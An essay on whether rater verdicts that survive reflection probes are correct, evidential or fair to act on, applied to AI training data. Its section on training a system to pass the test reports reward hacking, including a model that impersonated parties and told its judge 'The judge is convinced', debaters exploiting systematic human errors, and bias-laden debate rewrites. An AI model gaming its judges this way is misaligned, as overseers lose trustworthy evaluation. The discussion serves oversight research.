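| Surviving every probe… | What follows about the first rater's A | What follows if the second rater's B also survives |
|---|---|---|
| makes a verdict correct | A is correct for her. | B is correct for him, and neither has made a mistake. |
| is evidence that it is correct | A is more likely to be correct than before, if right verdicts survive more often than wrong ones. | If the question has one answer, one rater is wrong, and the two pieces of evidence roughly cancel out. |
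| makes it fair to act on | Training on A respects her considered opinion. | The developer needs a fair way to settle the disagreement, such as a vote. |

### Enoch's watch and Sobel's ice cream

Someone who wants to know the time may clean her watch and change its battery, which makes sense because the time doesn't depend on her watch. In *Why Idealize?* (2005), the philosopher David Enoch imagines that it did, so that it was three o'clock whenever the watch showed three. A weak battery then couldn't make the watch wrong. Enoch writes that "whatever the reading would be, that would be the right reading", in a passage quoted in Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009).

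Enoch argues against the view that something is good for a person because she would want it if she were better informed. If her wants make things good for her, there is no separate fact about what is good for her that her wants need to match, so it is unclear why they should be improved first. Defenders of the view want to improve them because people often want things that turn out badly for them. But Enoch thinks they can't justify this without admitting that some things are good for her whether or not she wants them.

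A developer who thinks that surviving reflection is what makes answer A correct has the same problem. He gives raters a fact sheet and sends exhausted ones home. If his reason for sending them home is that exhausted raters get the answer wrong, he is assuming that the correct answer doesn't depend on his test, which contradicts his view.

Enoch allows one exception, for people who openly propose to replace our ordinary notion of value with a revised one. The developer could likewise announce that, in training, "correct" will mean "survives these probes". That definition is consistent, but a doctor who asks whether to tell her patient wants to know more than which answer survived the probes.

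Sobel thinks better information serves a purpose even if nothing is good for a person independently of her wants. In a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best, the experimenter might have her cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry for each one, and vary the order. The experimenter doesn't need any idea of which flavour ought to win. These steps show her what each flavour is like, which is a fact, but not a fact about what is good for her. A woman may also long to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. She wants the marriage she imagines, and only better information would show whether she wants the one she would get.

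This defence fits some probes better than others. Waiting two weeks and varying the order of the arguments are a little like cleansing the palate, and a carrier's account of living with the result may correct a rater's idea of it. But a skilful essay for B might change her verdict without changing that idea.

Sobel also confines his defence to what is good for the person who has the wants. He grants that grounding other values in people's wants is far more contentious than grounding matters of taste in them. But the rater is judging what a hospital owes a stranger. Even if she understands both options perfectly, it isn't obvious why her wishes should settle what happens to him.

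The same difficulty limits the third reading. Dietrich and colleagues recount that Thaler and Sunstein want public policy to make people better off "as judged by themselves". That phrase is persuasive because the people judging live with the result. Acting on a rater's considered verdict may be fair to the rater but not to the patient. A developer who relies on fairness should therefore at least include people who have had genetic tests among the raters.

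Most developers probably have the second reading in mind. It requires right verdicts to survive reflection more often than wrong ones do, and researchers can check this only where they know the answers. Even where it holds on average, some wrong verdicts will survive any amount of reflection.

### Facts that no probe supplies

Reflection can't reveal a fact that a person has no way to work out. The woman with the high-school sweetheart could spend twenty minutes writing down her reasons and still be as sure as before.

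Suppose the fact sheet on the hospital question leaves out that a known variant can make life insurance more expensive. Of 100 raters who choose A, 90 keep it through every probe. The experimenter has made sure that the arguments add no facts, so insurance cannot come up in any of the probes. If 30 of the 90 would choose B on learning about it, a third of the stable verdicts depended on the omission, and the 90% survival rate would not reveal this.

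The best remedy is to search separately for relevant facts missing from the fact sheet. Before the study, the experimenter can ask carriers, genetic counsellors and people who declined testing what they would want a rater to know. Afterwards, the experimenter can publish the fact sheet, invite outsiders to submit missing facts, and give the best submissions to a random half of a new group of raters.

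He will never complete the sheet, because only people with a particular past can learn some facts. In Sobel's example, someone who has had many kisses can't find out what each would have been like as her first.

### Mistakes that raters share

If each of 101 raters has a 60% chance of being right and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if a shared prejudice lowers that chance to 40% on some question, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time, and adding raters makes it wrong more often. Asking the same raters again doesn't help, because they still have the prejudice.

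AI judges are an extreme case. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) examines juries made up of several verdicts from the same model. On one benchmark, the correlation between jurors' errors was 0.94 to 0.97 for models in the Qwen3 family and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. At a correlation near 1, if one juror gets an item wrong, nearly all the others do too. By the sample-size correction used for the hospital study, seven jurors with a correlation of 0.95 are equivalent to 7/(1 + 6 × 0.95), or about 1.04 independent ones. If this jury were tested only by repeating the question, its mistakes would look almost perfectly stable. Even jurors from different model families did not make independent errors when they all had the same prompt.

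Similarly, Carro and colleagues found that when the AI judges on a panel were copies of one model and most started from the same false belief, majority votes preserved the error. Panels of seven were not reliably more accurate than panels of three (56% and 54%). Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in panels of seven that mixed models and personas, but lowered it slightly in uniform panels. Because the mixed panels varied both models and personas, it is unclear which helped.

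Human raters are less alike than copies of a program, but they may share a culture, a language and the website that recruited them. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, list biased and context-sensitive judgment first among five bottlenecks in human supervision. The experimenter can recruit groups that are unlikely to share a particular bias and report each group's survival rate separately. If A is stable among raters in Germany but not in Japan, its stability depends on something about the raters, but the experimenter still doesn't know which group is mistaken. Agreement between the groups is better evidence for A, unless nearly everybody has the same bias.

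### Wanting to seem consistent

A rater may remember that she chose A and repeat it so as not to look fickle. It is hard to say how common this is. If people kept opinions mainly to protect their self-image, the opinions they see as part of who they are should last longest. A study of 148 American students did not find this. The students gave their attitudes to Barack Obama, football, fast food, coffee and Muslims twice, about three weeks apart. Opinions they considered self-defining were no more stable than the rest once the analysis accounted for how certain they were, how important they found the topic and several other features.

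This is only slightly reassuring, because someone can want to look consistent to an experimenter even about a topic that means nothing to her. To measure the effect of that wish, the experimenter can bring back half of the raters to judge the same patient again and the other half to judge a new patient, who has a different condition but presents the same conflict between a warning and a wish not to know. A rater who chooses to tell the first patient but not the second hasn't visibly contradicted herself. The experimenter should first check, with other people, that the two cases divide opinion equally and that people usually judge both the same way. If many more raters then switch on the new patient than on the original one, some of the apparent stability probably came from wanting to look consistent.

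### Convictions that outlast arguments

People tend to keep an opinion longer if they think it has a moral basis. At Ohio State University, 454 students rated their attitude to alcohol twice, about two months apart. A one-point difference in the first rating predicted a difference of 0.83 points in the second among students who saw it as more of a moral matter, and 0.67 points among those who saw it as less of one. Across five such studies, covering 19 topics and delays of two days to two months, more moralised attitudes were more stable overall, although the effect varied between topics.

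Psychologists have made people more resistant to persuasion simply by leading them to think that their existing view rested on moral concerns. This can protect a wrong opinion as well as a right one, and opponents in a dispute may both regard their views as moral. An experimenter might therefore raise the survival rate of both A and B by introducing the hospital question as a matter of conscience, without giving anyone a better reason for either answer.

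Such convictions don't resist every argument equally. In one comparison, people with more moralised attitudes were harder to persuade with practical arguments, but not with arguments that appealed to moral concerns. For a rater who thinks patients have a right to know, a case for B based on the patient's right *not* to know would therefore be a better test than one based on the cost of follow-up examinations. The experimenter can also ask each rater how far her verdict rests on moral conviction. If only the raters with strong convictions keep A, its stability may be due to how they hold their opinions in general.

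### Persuasion that lasts

In the hospital protocol, the experimenter asks again after two weeks to find out whether a rater who gave in to a counterargument was just being polite. Asking again works less well against persuasion that changes her mind for months.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* found changes that outlived the conversation. When people had rated an event at exactly 5, its chatbot chose at random whether to push their rating up or down. Suppose it moves one such person to 7 and another to 3, and both still give their new ratings a month later. If the event has a correct rating, at least one of them is now further from it, and waiting another month won't show which. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, only the shift towards moral rules clearly faded, but that would be a poor reason to conclude that outcomes matter more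 than rules.

Experimenters can estimate how much a verdict's stability depends on the persuader. They can assign raters with no firm view to a chatbot that argues for A or to an equally skilled one that argues for B, then ask them again a month later. If most raters in each group still give the answer their chatbot argued for, stability is no guide to which answer is right.

They can also explain the chatbot's methods to the raters and ask them again. A rater may have moved to B because of a touching story about a man who never wanted to know. If she goes back to A when she learns that the chatbot chose that story over hundreds of less dramatic ones for its emotional effect, her verdict for B was stable only while she didn't know how the chatbot had persuaded her.

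### Training a system to pass the test

All these errors become more dangerous if a developer rewards an AI system for answers that people still approve of after the probes. Training will then favour those answers whether or not they are right.

Suppose raters approve 1,000 answers, 600 of them rightly and 400 wrongly. As in the earlier example, 80% of the right verdicts and 50% of the wrong ones survive a counterargument, so a surviving approval has a 71% chance of being right. But the 50% is an average, and perhaps 360 of the mistaken approvals survive 45% of the time, while the other 40, for answers that flatter a common prejudice, survive 95% of the time. A system that learns to maximise survival will produce more and more answers like those 40, because no other kind scores as well. The test was fairly informative about ordinary answers, but it now favours answers that raters wrongly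 approve and keep approving after a counterargument. If some right approvals also survive 95% of the time, the outcome depends on how easily the system can produce each kind, which the average survival rates don't show.

The UK's AI Security Institute discusses a version of this problem for debate in *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. A procedure can cope with random human errors by asking enough times. If people are systematically wrong about a question, however, the procedure has to rely on different questions. Let H(x) be a person's answer to question x, and assume that she is wrong on at most a small share ε of the questions drawn from some distribution μ:

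P(H(x) is wrong) ≤ ε, for x drawn from μ.

Suppose ε is 1% and μ is a set of 10,000 ordinary questions. People would be wrong about at most 100 of them, but AI debaters training to win may steer every debate towards those 100. People could then be wrong about all the questions they actually face.

The institute's proposed remedy lets the debater who attacks a claim overwrite the human's answers, as long as his rule for choosing which answers to overwrite covers at most a share ε of questions. In theory, with debaters of unlimited ability, the claim then wins only if some argument for it can withstand errors on that share of questions. A case for A that depended entirely on one emotive comparison would probably fail.

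The protocol does not specify whether to measure ε on ordinary questions or on those that the debaters produce. A commenter on the post asked how anyone could verify ε on questions without known answers. One reply suggested giving some questions to larger, more expert teams with more time, which would expose many mistakes but not those that the teams share.

Carro and colleagues describe a paper in which Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) call the exploitation of such weaknesses "judge hacking". Voudouris, Witte and Akata show that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argue that varied juries may reduce the risk. They also stress the worst case, the most misleading claim a debater could find. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters argued for assigned statements, so their results concern the average case. Their finding that people corrected more mistakes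 than they introduced might not hold against a system that searched for exceptions.

Researchers have seen something similar happen to an AI judge during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model trained without an opponent began using impersonation and remarks such as "The judge is convinced". Adding an opponent helped. When the team used a weaker judge, a further rebuttal by the first model brought accuracy almost back to the level reached with a normal judge and an opponent. Even so, the judge's verdicts became less reliable as training continued, at about the same rate in both cases. Bowkis and colleagues expect a similar pattern in research by AI systems, because optimisation tends to leave the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

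Developers are therefore safer using stability as an occasional audit than as a reward. They should keep some probes out of training and draw their questions with known answers from the kinds of material the trained system produces. If they keep adjusting the system until it passes the audit, the audit becomes part of the training.

### Right verdicts that people give up

Reflection can also dislodge correct verdicts. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read AI debates about detective stories and name the culprit. In most debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to exploit a bias, for instance with jargon, extra length or logical fallacies. This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, which sometimes accused an innocent suspect. The effect may be smaller for ordinary bad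 arguments, since the team kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one AI judge. Each person judged once, so nobody reversed a verdict, but a counterargument with the same tricks could plausibly lead raters to abandon a correct answer.

Tiredness may also reverse a well-founded verdict, without any argument. A rater who chose A for a good reason at ten in the morning may pick B after ninety minutes of medical cases because she can no longer keep the man's brothers and children in mind. Experimenters shouldn't assume the later verdict is more considered. When a reversal comes late in a session, they can ask again at the start of another day and give most weight to the answers the rater gave when she was fresh.

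On some questions, wavering is the accurate response. Suppose the reasons for A and B are equally strong. A rater who sees this but has to choose may pick A today and B in two weeks, even though she still thinks they are tied. Another rater who picks A every time will have a perfect survival rate, but if he thinks A is clearly better, he is wrong.

Rating on a scale from 0 (B is clearly better) to 100 (A is clearly better) helps show why raters reverse their verdicts. If reversals cluster around 50, the question is probably close, but if raters jump from 90 to 10, something else is unsettling them. When a rater consistently says the question is close, the developer can treat that as her endorsed judgment.

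A rater can also reasonably change her verdict because her values have changed. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues write in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* that people's values shift with the situation and over the years. Someone who cares for a dying parent between two sessions may come to value peace of mind more and early warning less. If the correct answer is whatever she would say on reflection, A may have been correct for her in March and B in September.

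### Was B her view all along?

When a rater moves from A to B, a developer may assume that A was a slip and B was her real view all along. Many economists reason this way about choices that break the axioms. They assume that people have consistent underlying preferences, which inattention or poor reasoning can obscure, and that policy should serve those preferences. Thaler, quoted by Dietrich and colleagues, says that he and Sunstein want to reduce "what people would themselves call errors".

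Savage called his own first choice an error. Dietrich and colleagues think his reasoning was coherent but doesn't give these economists what they need to recover a hidden preference. They have to know which choice to correct, so they have to find a mistake in how that choice came about. An inconsistency alone doesn't identify one. Take someone who chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x. Reversing the first choice gives the order y, z, x. Reversing the second gives z, x, y, and reversing the third gives x, y, z. All three orders are consistent, and we can't tell from the choices which one she held all along. Savage, too, could have become consistent by keeping Gamble 4 and giving up the certain $500,000.

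They also draw on the philosopher John Broome, who doubts that people can get from believing that rationality requires something to meeting the requirement. A rater may accept that she should judge similar patients alike, but she can't work out from this belief alone whether to inform both or neither. Savage avoided this difficulty by reasoning about the gambles themselves rather than about what rationality requires. A rater can do likewise by comparing the patients. If she ends up at B, she has reached that view by reasoning and need not have held it before.

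In training data, a reasoned reversal shouldn't count toward the error rate, which measures how often people misreport a view they already have. If someone chooses A before hearing a counterargument and B after it, the developer should record both choices and when each was made, and give a separate reason for using one or the other.

One reply from defenders of reconsidered choices is that Gilboa's criterion depends only on whether a person wants to change her choice after seeing an analysis of it, not on hidden preferences. If she does, the new choice is better in her own present judgment. That supports treating B as fair to act on, even if she didn't favour B before.

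They can also point out that A is no more her real view than the later verdict is. If she had no settled preference, her first verdict also depended on the wording and on whatever came to mind. Kahneman and Tversky argued in 1979 that people normally correct inconsistent preferences once they notice them, but often have no opportunity to discover that they are breaking rules they wish to obey. "Normally" was too strong, since Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants changed their choices to fit the rule in only about half of such cases. Still, a developer who always kept the first verdict would deny raters the opportunity to discover and correct their inconsistencies.

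Sobel's account of well-being suggests another reply. A parent may urge a child to try pineapple because she might like it. If she would love the taste, pineapple can be good for her even if she doesn't already want it. Similarly, a rater's later verdict may deserve more weight because she now understands the options better. This reasoning applies to a rater who moved to B after grasping what it is like to live with an unwanted diagnosis, but not to one who moved because the essay for B was better written.

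Some reversals expose an earlier mistake. A rater who says she had forgotten the man's brothers has found a mistake she could have noticed the first time. The experimenter can ask everyone who switches what, if anything, they had got wrong, and compare their replies with the reasons they gave at the start. If a rater can say only that she sees the case differently now, the experimenter has two sincere verdicts from one person and needs some further reason to prefer the later one.
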